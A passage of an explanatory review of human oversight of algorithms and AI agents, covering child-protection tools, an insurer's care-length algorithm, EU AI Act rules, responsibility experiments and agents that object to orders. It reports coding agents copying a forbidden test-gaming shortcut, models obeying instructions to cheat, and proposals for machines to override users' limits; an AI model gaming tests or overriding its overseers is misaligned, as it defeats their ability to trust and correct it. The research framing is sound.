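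This shows that the workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced, but not that the tool and the workers together made the system much fairer, because the gap was already only 7.8 points before the tool was introduced. The original analysis also found the tool alone more accurate than the workers. The corrected data reversed this result, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

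Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of about five workers access to risk scores for some reported families but not others, in a sample of 4,681. The teams could ignore the scores. Access to the scores reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent, although the teams investigated no more families overall. With the scores, they also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children. This last result needs caution because Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

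The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score freed them from searching through family history and drew their attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the tool decide was legally and practically impossible.

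These workers had information the program lacked, relevant training and, in the trial, colleagues to argue with. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had some professional experience but otherwise lacked these advantages. This is probably why the results differ, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

### A person who decides whether others see the prediction

Human oversight can also include deciding whether people see a machine's output at all. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), 754 people played the dictator game. An AI used details such as their age and education to predict roughly how much they would give. People who saw no prediction gave 35.8 per cent of their money on average, while those who saw one gave 31.5 per cent. They may have given less because being told what they would do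 felt like a threat to their freedom.

A third group learned that a human expert had tried the AI and decided whether to show them its prediction. This group gave 31.1 per cent, and the amount didn't differ significantly between people who were shown the prediction and people who weren't. Involving a human expert therefore didn't restore people's generosity. But there were only three experts, and they judged the tool as a whole instead of checking each prediction, so this is weak evidence about case-by-case review.

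### Reviewers measured against the algorithm

The story of the woman in the nursing home resembles a real dispute. The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now suing.

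NaviHealth's case managers could disagree with its algorithm's estimate of how long a patient would stay in a nursing home. According to documents obtained by the news outlet STAT, the company told them in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, and in 2023 narrowed the target to 1 per cent. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

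Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe an earlier patient whose stay the algorithm had estimated at 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and the payment denial followed two days later. One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. STAT's summary of its reporting for the Online Journalism Awards calls the 1 per cent an overall target, so case managers may have had more freedom with individual patients, but they would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones elsewhere.

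UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that it follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true even if STAT's account is right, because a tool can have no official role in coverage decisions while the staff who assess patients risk their jobs by departing from its predictions.

The often-quoted "90 per cent error rate" for the algorithm comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so we can't infer from the figure how many of the other refusals were wrong. If the figure is accurate, though, the company's own review missed many mistakes that became apparent on appeal.

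No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. The federal court in Minnesota dismissed part of the case in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promises (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs say that plan documents promised that clinicians would make decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that could show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

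### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and lending, to prevent or minimise risks to people's fundamental rights. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to over-reliance. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

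These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The abilities on this list mostly concern information, competence and authority, but time and motive matter just as much. A company could neglect both while appearing to comply. For example, an insurer could give every reviewer a button for reversing decisions and a course on over-reliance, then discipline those who use the button too often. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet the demands at each decision. Awareness of a risk may not be enough either, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic program could lead them to discriminate.

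### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. He argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, yet the policies make faulty programs look acceptable. An agency that couldn't defend letting an unreliable program cut off benefits may be able to defend it if a person reviews the decisions. The agency can also blame that reviewer for mistakes.

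The child-protection trial is evidence against a strong version of the first claim, because outcomes were better when workers could consult a tool and overrule it. But the trial covered one tool in one county with experienced teams, which isn't enough to assume that review will work elsewhere. The second claim therefore still applies to any agency that adds a reviewer without testing what the reviewer achieves.

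Green proposes institutional review in two stages, rather than dropping oversight or banning algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the program is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then get to review this justification, and the agency could not use the program without approval. If a program violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, adding a reviewer would not make it permissible. An agency could submit a trial like Grimon and Mills's as evidence, though few could easily run one. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness when the program affects an unpopular minority.

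Another response is to redesign the reviewer's work. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses than when they checked everything. The workshops involved only four small groups and collected opinions and prototypes, so they don't show that the new designs catch more errors. But concentrating on selected cases fits the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer with 200 well-chosen cases did better than one with 1,000.

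Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop their expertise through contact with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and that a confident AI may discourage them from asking a colleague. The child-protection trial provides some support for this, as the tool improved equity more in larger teams. At the insurer, the reviewer could talk to the nursing home's staff before refusing further payment. She could also see the outcome of every appeal against her decisions, and so learn of mistakes that otherwise only the family would discover.

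These proposals work best together. Institutional review can stop a bad program before anyone uses it, but it won't reveal that this particular woman has nobody to help her at night. A reviewer with a well-designed job and good colleagues may notice that, but can't make up for a program that no agency should have bought.

### Reviewers who lose their skills

Even well-designed human review may get worse with time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued that AI agents make this worse. An agent's user often has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plans and approving its actions one after another. She gets tired of approving and stops reading closely. Because the agent does the work, she also gradually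 loses the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and use them in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, later versions may produce more confident and oversimplified plans, which reviewers will examine even less. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and have not shown that it occurs.

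The evidence for lost skills is suggestive. It includes studies of automation, people's own reports of struggling to pay attention, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies or reports measures how well someone reviews moral decisions after a year of working with an AI agent. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) maps the risks of AI agents at work, and 17 per cent of its scenarios involve workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. That figure shows how prominent the worry is, but it doesn't measure how often workers stop checking.

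One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences won't produce them if people prefer agreeable answers that lower their guard.

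Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that don't require judgment, grouping related actions for review, giving reviewers regular breaks, and moving them between tasks. They also recommend that nobody review a decision they benefit from, and that organisations stop rewarding volume. Some of these measures work even when the reviewer is tired. Other proposals are less certain to work. One is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's, but this did badly in the experiment with heart sounds. They also propose tracking how quickly people approve decisions and planting known errors to see who notices, but warn that employers could misuse such data for surveillance.

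The insurer could protect its reviewers' skills by having them decide some cases each week without seeing the program's estimate. A doctor from outside the company could then examine the cases where the reviewers and the program disagree. Managers would have to keep those disagreements out of performance reviews, or the reviewers would soon learn to guess the estimate.

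## Keeping a person responsible for the outcome

Suppose the insurer now gives its reviewer the time, information and authority to keep paying for the woman's nursing home. The reviewer may still not want to decide, because she will feel responsible if she stops the payments and the woman falls at home. She might feel less responsible if the program had decided. Other people are further from the consequences. The manager who set the target for length of stay never meets a patient, and the company that built the program can say that the insurer chose to use it. A designer therefore needs to know how the structure of a team affects who feels responsible and who gets blamed, and whether feeling responsible or being blamed makes people behave better.

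### Why people hand hard choices to a machine

Earlier research found that people generally dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested what people do when they face such a decision themselves, in two experiments with 5,639 participants. In the basic task, participants chose between a default donation of $5, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a donation of $7, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. When the decision was real, the researchers carried it out for one participant in ten.

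Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI they knew nothing about and others to a randomly chosen participant. Those who delegated would never learn the result. Most participants in both experiments decided for themselves, but more delegated to the AI than to a person. In the first experiment, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to the person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the US, 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI and 18.3 per cent to the person.

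People may delegate a decision because they want to hand over responsibility for it, though few participants in the first experiment admitted to this. Thirteen of those who delegated to the AI gave this reason (19 per cent), as did 12 of the far smaller group who delegated to a person (44 per cent). Most of the extra delegation to the AI came from people who said it would make a better decision.

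Hüholt and Szech think this belief was partly an excuse. In the second experiment, the decision was real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated AI's moral abilities at an average of 2.81 on a five-point scale when the decision was real, compared with 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave an average rating of 2.47 in both cases. Nobody had learned anything new about the AI, so the pressure of a real decision seems to have improved people's opinion of it. The effect is small, however, and some people may simply have trusted an AI more than a stranger.

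People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. If reviewers can pass cases to the program whenever they like, the insurer may lose their judgment on the hardest ones.

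### Whether delegating protects people from blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied how others react when a delegated task goes wrong. They had 149 people solve ten logic puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors as often as the participants did. One randomly picked answer determined whether a third person got a bonus. That person could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away.

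Even after a failure, people gave a small reward on average. In the algorithm group, they gave €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to someone who had delegated. In the group with human agents, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Delegating to a machine seems to have softened the reaction. But Feier and colleagues tested the two groups separately and did not report a direct comparison, so this is fairly weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects someone better than delegating to a person.

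Participants did not take much advantage of the effect. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, but the difference was not significant. Those who thought they had made many errors were the most likely to delegate. Feier and colleagues worry that companies will be more calculating once they know about the effect.

People who delegate a decision to a computer can't count on the public to lower its standards. For *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 2,658 people in the UK and the US judged what would be appropriate in simple money games. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion. The British participants rated 11 ways of splitting £10, made either by a person or by a language model acting for that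 person. They rated an equal split the most appropriate in both cases, but they rated eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model made them.

The American participants found it as appropriate for a model to reject an unfair offer as for a person, so people don't seem to object to machines enforcing fairness.

The harsher British ratings seem to conflict with the leniency that Feier and colleagues found, possibly because Feier's algorithm made mistakes in puzzles, while the language model chose how to treat someone. The ratings also don't measure how severely people would punish whoever delegated the decision. The public might forgive an insurer's program for miscalculating a length of stay but not for putting savings ahead of patients.

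### Sharing a decision with a computer

People can also share a decision with a machine without handing it over. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), 399 people played a version of the dictator game. The dictator could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or choose €10 for each. Some dictators decided alone. Others decided with another person or a computer, and the selfish split then went ahead only if both chose it.

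On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. The reported averages imply a drop of about 16 points for people who shared it with a computer. People felt about as responsible and as guilty with a computer as with a human partner. They made slightly fewer selfish choices with the computer, but the difference was not significant.

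Several differences between the studies may explain why the type of partner mattered in the donation experiments but not here. The donors could avoid the decision entirely and never learn the outcome, while every dictator had to choose and could guarantee the equal split by choosing it. The dictators could also gain money, whereas the donors could only avoid an uncomfortable choice. Kirchkamp and Strobel told participants that the computer would be selfish as often as earlier human players had been, which left little room to imagine that it knew better. Hüholt and Szech gave no information about their AI. Only about 60 people made decisions in each of Kirchkamp and Strobel's groups, so their 2016 experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people's views of AI have probably changed since then.

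For the insurer, this suggests giving the reviewer a decision she can't hand off, and telling her plainly how the program works and how often it is wrong.

### When a machine learns from many people

A person's share of the responsibility can become tiny when an algorithm learns from many people's choices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), 127 people divided money between themselves and another participant in 30 rounds. An algorithm learned from these choices and then made a 31st, which accounted for half of the pair's earnings.

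In rounds where the selfish option gave the decider more and the other player less, people chose selfishly 66 per cent of the time when the algorithm learned from them alone. The figure was 80 per cent when the algorithm also learned from other people, whether there were 99 of them or only one. Whether responsibility was shared apparently mattered more than how many people shared it.

Money could also explain this. Someone with little influence over the 31st choice can't earn much by training the algorithm well, and might take more in the earlier rounds to make up for it. Klockmann and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each person alone trained an algorithm that decided for a different pair. These people had nothing to gain from the training, yet they chose selfishly only 69 per cent of the time. This suggests that responsibility is the cause, although each group had only about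 30 deciders and the researchers did not measure how responsible they felt.

In every version, one of the first 30 choices also paid out directly, so a selfish choice could always cost the other player money. People became more selfish even though this part of their responsibility hadn't changed. Reviewers may therefore take less care over the patients whose cases they are deciding if they know that the insurer will train its program on the pooled decisions of 100 staff.

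### The operator as crumple zone

Someone working beside a machine when it fails may be treated much more harshly than the people Feier and colleagues studied, who chose to use one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

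One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. The warning system also made the pilots' task harder. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

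In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said the Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, investigators reported the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

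Elish does not claim that these operators made no mistakes, and a few famous accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced. After the Therac-25 overdoses, by contrast, most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of misplaced blame immediately after a sudden, highly publicised accident. An organisation could protect them by not naming anyone until it has established what the operator could see and do.

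### Taking options away from the overseer

To reduce accidents, a designer might prevent the overseer from choosing dangerous actions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second flights. After 30 seconds, a sound announced a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

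Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash, and felt less able to foresee or understand it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Although participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible.

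The one-option group also made the most accurate choices in the first nine flights, since they could select only the right action. Restricting them to one option made the drone safer but weakened their sense of responsibility. People with two options kept that sense but chose no more accurately than people with six, so the drone was no safer. If a law requires human oversight so that somebody is responsible, the safest interface may defeat the law's purpose.

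An AI that removed the tempting mistakes might improve safety and still leave people a real choice. The experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) did not test this. The wrong actions it left available were the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so people with two options had to choose between the right action and a tempting mistake.

The simulated AI also never removed the right action from the overseer's options, but a real AI sometimes will. If only one option is left, the overseer can't correct the mistake, even though correcting the machine is the main reason to have her there.

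A feeling of responsibility can also be mistaken. Nothing could have saved the drone in the last flight, yet people with several options felt more responsible for crashing it than people with one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes, which the one-option group had mostly avoided. Even so, a designer could exploit this feeling by adding a second, useless button to make the overseer accept blame for a crash she could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not count as oversight under laws such as the EU AI Act.

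Restricting people to one option worsens their experience of the work even when nothing goes wrong. In the same experiment, participants restricted to one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than the other groups did, and both effects grew over time. These effects could matter more to someone who does the job every day than to participants who did it for 40 minutes.

If only one action is safe, it would be more honest to let the machine take it and hold whoever approved the machine responsible. If the overseer's judgment is supposed to matter, the interface could grey out risky actions but let her restore one with a second press and explain her choice afterwards.

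### Deciding who answers for what

These studies support some design choices better than others. The table applies five of them to the insurer.

| Design choice | What the insurer would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name one decider for each class of decision | Name a reviewer for each refusal, and a medical director for the cases the program handles alone | Indirect: people who trained an algorithm alone were less selfish in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, but nobody there tested naming a person |
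| Match authority to blame | Hold a reviewer to account only for refusals she could realistically have reversed | Partly tested: Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility, while Elish argues from accidents |
| Record who chose what | Log the program's estimate, the options shown, the time available and the reviewer's choice | Argued for only |
| Make people answer for thresholds and targets | Have a named manager sign each target and explain the refusals that follow from it | Argued for only: Feier and colleagues call for companies, and ultimately individuals, to be liable |
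| Trace outcomes back to whoever delegated | Tell staff what happened to the patients whose cases they passed to the program | Suggested by Hüholt and Szech for future research |

Naming a decider is easy, but it can do harm if her authority doesn't match her responsibility. American aviation rules have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish points out that this responsibility stayed the same while computers took over much of the control. If the insurer put a reviewer's name on every refusal but gave her two minutes per case and a manager who punished reversals, the name would mainly give angry families someone to blame.

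Many organisations ask two people to sign important decisions. A second signature can catch mistakes, but the experiments on shared decisions suggest that each signer may feel less responsible. The insurer could make each signer responsible for a separate question. For example, one could confirm that the medical facts are complete, and the other could decide whether to stop paying.

Records can protect a reviewer or help managers blame her. "Approved by reviewer" looks the same in a log whether she studied the file for 10 minutes or had 20 seconds and no access to the nursing home's notes. The log should therefore include the conditions she worked under, who set the threshold that sent her the case, and who chose the target.

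Accountability for targets may be the most important item in the table, because a single target can affect thousands of refusals. If STAT's account of naviHealth is right, the people who set its target for length of stay had more influence over refusals than any one case manager. But holding managers personally liable could backfire. A manager who fears blame might send every case to a reviewer so that someone else's name is on each refusal. The insurer can discourage this by also holding the manager responsible for how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time the reviewer has for them.

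It is less certain that a stronger sense of responsibility would improve conduct. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants felt clearly less responsible when they shared a decision with another person, but they were not significantly more likely to choose selfishly. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, sharing the training did change people's choices. If the insurer adopts these measures, it should therefore check whether wrongful refusals fall, rather than rely on reviewers saying they feel more responsible.

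## Letting the machine refuse, warn or report

Suppose the insurer's reviewer relies on a software agent's summary of the woman's file. The file includes a note from the nursing home that nobody can help her at night. A manager who is behind on her target for length of stay tells the agent to leave that note out. The reviewer never sees the note, so human review can't catch the omission. The agent could flag it, but only if its designers gave it a way to object. Otherwise it may well obey, as most of the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested did when someone told them to cheat.

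### Six ways to object

The table lists the agent's options, roughly from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Response | What the agent does | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks the manager whether she really wants to leave out a note about the patient's safety | A sign that the order is unusual | A few seconds | The manager, by confirming |
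| Warn | Adds that the reviewer may wrongly stop the payments | Some knowledge of the likely harm | A few seconds, and less attention to the next warning | The manager, by carrying on |
| Require a reason | Continues only after she has typed a reason, which it stores | Someone who reads the reasons | A minute or two, and some irritation | The manager, but on the record |
| Refuse | Does not write the summary without the note | A clear rule, and another way to get the work done | A delay while someone does the work by hand | The manager, by writing it herself, or whoever can change the rule |
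| Alert a third party | Sends the order to the medical director | A recipient with time, authority and discretion | An investigation, and suspicion of an innocent manager | The director can dismiss the alert, but nobody can unsend it |
| Block | Stops anyone from sending the summary without the note | Control of the whole system, and near certainty | Work stops, and a patient may lose care | A named person outside the manager's department, reachable at once |

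An agent can combine these. For example, it might carry out an order and report it, or refuse without telling anyone else.

False alarms matter because wrongful orders are rare. Suppose the agent gets 10,000 instructions a month, of which 20 are wrongful. It objects to 18 of these and to 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, which makes about 100 false alarms. Roughly 85 per cent of its objections are therefore mistaken. Handling the false alarms takes staff about 17 minutes a month if each is a question they can answer in ten seconds, but it takes the medical director 50 hours if each goes to her and she spends half an hour on it.

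If objections always worked, an objection would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the order is wrongful exceeds C ÷ (B + C), where C is the harm a false alarm does and B is the harm a justified objection prevents. For example, if a needless question does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, asking is worthwhile at a chance of 1 per cent. Blocking the order requires a chance of more than 50 per cent if a mistaken block does as much harm as a justified one prevents.

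### Do people listen?

The manager can click past a question or a warning, so these help only if people take notice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people give orders to a small robot that protested aloud against one of the orders. Some participants worked with a humanoid robot and others with a robot of a different shape. The shape did not significantly affect how people behaved or how much agency they thought the robot had.

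They might still have been responding to the voice rather than the argument. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz examined this possibility in *When Robots Object* and reported evidence that a protest in words is useful even if the robot doesn't speak it. This is encouraging for the insurer, whose agent can object only in text on a screen.

But comparing two robots that both protest can't show how many people a protest stops. The lab participants also had less reason to insist than a manager who could lose her bonus. The insurer should count how often its managers withdraw an order after a warning, and check whether they do so less often after the first few months.

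### A question can sound like consent

A badly chosen question can do harm, even though asking looks like the safest option. An agent that asks, "Should I leave the note out of the summary only, or out of the whole file?" implies that either would be fine.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this kind of reply with 58 people online. Participants first watched a video that presented two computers as important laboratory equipment, then rated how permissible it would be for a robot to knock one over. Most considered it clearly wrong. Half then watched someone tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the left or right one. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. When everyone rated the act again, the first group's ratings had risen more than the second's,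 by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself may have caused the change, since only one group heard a person ask for something wrong. A follow-up with 80 people, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), largely removes this doubt. Everyone watched the same office worker ask a robot to steal "the cash box". In one version the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, and in the other it said it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible. They also rated the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate.

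Nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing or just avoided weakening it. Both studies recorded onlookers' opinions minutes after a short video, so they don't show that anyone behaved worse or that the effect lasted.

The fault in the robot's software was that it asked for clarification of an ambiguous order before doing any moral check. The software in the follow-up first checks whether each possible meaning is morally allowed. If all of them are forbidden, it refuses and explains why. If only one is allowed, it assumes the person meant that one and tells them so. This saves time, but the assumption can be wrong, so the machine should wait for confirmation when a mistake would be serious.

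### Giving the real reason

Designers may prefer that an agent give a technical excuse when it refuses, such as "the template requires this field". This avoids an argument with the manager, but it also suggests that the agent would obey if the template were different.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping colleague. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The robot either refused without giving a reason or said that the act was wrong, that it would probably fail, or both. Each participant chose the reply they preferred for three such orders. In 258 of the 291 choices, they preferred a reply that gave the moral reason, and they were almost evenly divided on whether the robot should also mention its limited ability.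 They chose the reply that mentioned only its limited ability 13 times.

The participants watched somebody else give the orders, and nearly all of them thought the orders were wrong. A manager may well prefer the excuse to a moral objection to their own order. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a refusal should match the severity of the violation, and Hanson and colleagues cite their finding that a mismatch can make a robot less likeable. So the agent could start with "I've kept the note about night care because the reviewer needs it to judge whether she is safe at home." This gives the moral reason without accusing the manager, which is sensible when the note might just be out of date.

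### Warnings among machines

Teams increasingly include several agents that build on each other's work, so an agent may also need to object to stop a bad habit from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test. Ninety-four per cent of agents broke this rule when the team's shared record contained a colleague's forbidden shortcut, labelled as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

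Warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent. In smaller teams, where the record did not show whether the shortcut had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

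But warnings were far less effective once the record labelled the shortcut as accepted. With the label, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent after the same warning without it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every shortcut, about a third of the agents who then saw a shortcut in the record cheated.

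Where the warning appeared may matter too. A message in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84, while an honest agent's note in the record reduced it only from 81 to 78 of 84. But the second comparison used an accepted shortcut, which probably explains part of the difference.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with no people in the team. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted shortcut. Still, the insurer has reason to deliver objections before anyone marks a summary as complete. If a summary without the note is marked as complete, other agents may use it as an example, so the insurer would be wise to remove it from the shared files as well as correct it.

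### What a guide dog does

A guide dog learns to obey its handler, but also to stay put when the handler says "forward" and a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machine teammates need the same ability, and describes five steps, based on earlier work with Peter Stone. The manager's order shows how they would work:

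1. The agent has a standing goal, which is to give the reviewer what she needs for a correct decision.
2. It works out what the manager wants right now, which is a summary without the note.
3. It infers the plan behind the order, perhaps that the reviewer will stop the payments because she doesn't know about the nights.
4. It checks whether that plan fits the standing goal, and finds that it doesn't.
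5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as offering a shorter summary that keeps the note, asking for an explanation or refusing.

The third step, inferring the person's plan, distinguishes this from simply rejecting a bad command. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot suggests another route straight away instead of waiting to refuse at the kerb. But the machine is also most likely to go wrong at this step, so it should usually ask before it refuses. The manager, for example, may have learned that the woman's son has hired a night carer, in which case leaving out the old note is reasonable.

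How far a machine may depart from its instructions depends on how much autonomy it has. At Mirsky's lower levels, it may only offer help unprompted or ignore an unsafe command, as a guide dog does when it stays put. At the next level, it may briefly take control, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At higher levels, it may break limits people have set for it.

Mirsky supports the proposal with examples rather than an experiment, and some of the examples are debatable. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The user may have had a good reason to dismiss it, and now has a document that differs from the one she approved. In another, a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. The pause could save the patient, but it could also interrupt the stitch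 that would have stopped the bleeding. Stopping is not always safe, so designers have to decide for each task what the machine should do while it waits.

Mirsky also warns that a machine whose disobedience contradicts people's intuition may lose their trust even when it is right. The best settings to begin with are therefore those where the machine's goal clearly matches the person's, as with a guide robot and a blind person. An insurer under pressure to cut costs is a harder case.

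### A machine as compliance officer

The insurer could go further and have an agent check that managers follow the company's rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, ran five studies on how the public sees this role, which they distinguish from deciding what the rules should be.

In the first four studies, participants read about a fictional company that had either an AI or a human executive check its ethical conduct, with the work described the same way in both cases. People were somewhat more willing to buy the company's running shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale, with 259 participants). Results were similar for milk and T-shirts among 396 students. The gap was larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21, with 299 participants), where the score combined how appropriate people found the checks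 with their willingness to become customers. People were less suspicious that the AI had ulterior motives, which seems to explain part of its advantage.

Nyilasy and colleagues tested that explanation directly by telling some of 601 participants that the compliance officer, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. They expected this to remove the AI's advantage, but willingness to buy fell by about 1.3 points for both, and the AI kept a small lead.

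The fifth study asked 302 people whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average answer was close to the midpoint for enforcing existing rules (46.9), but clearly favored the human for deciding what the rules should be (34.5).

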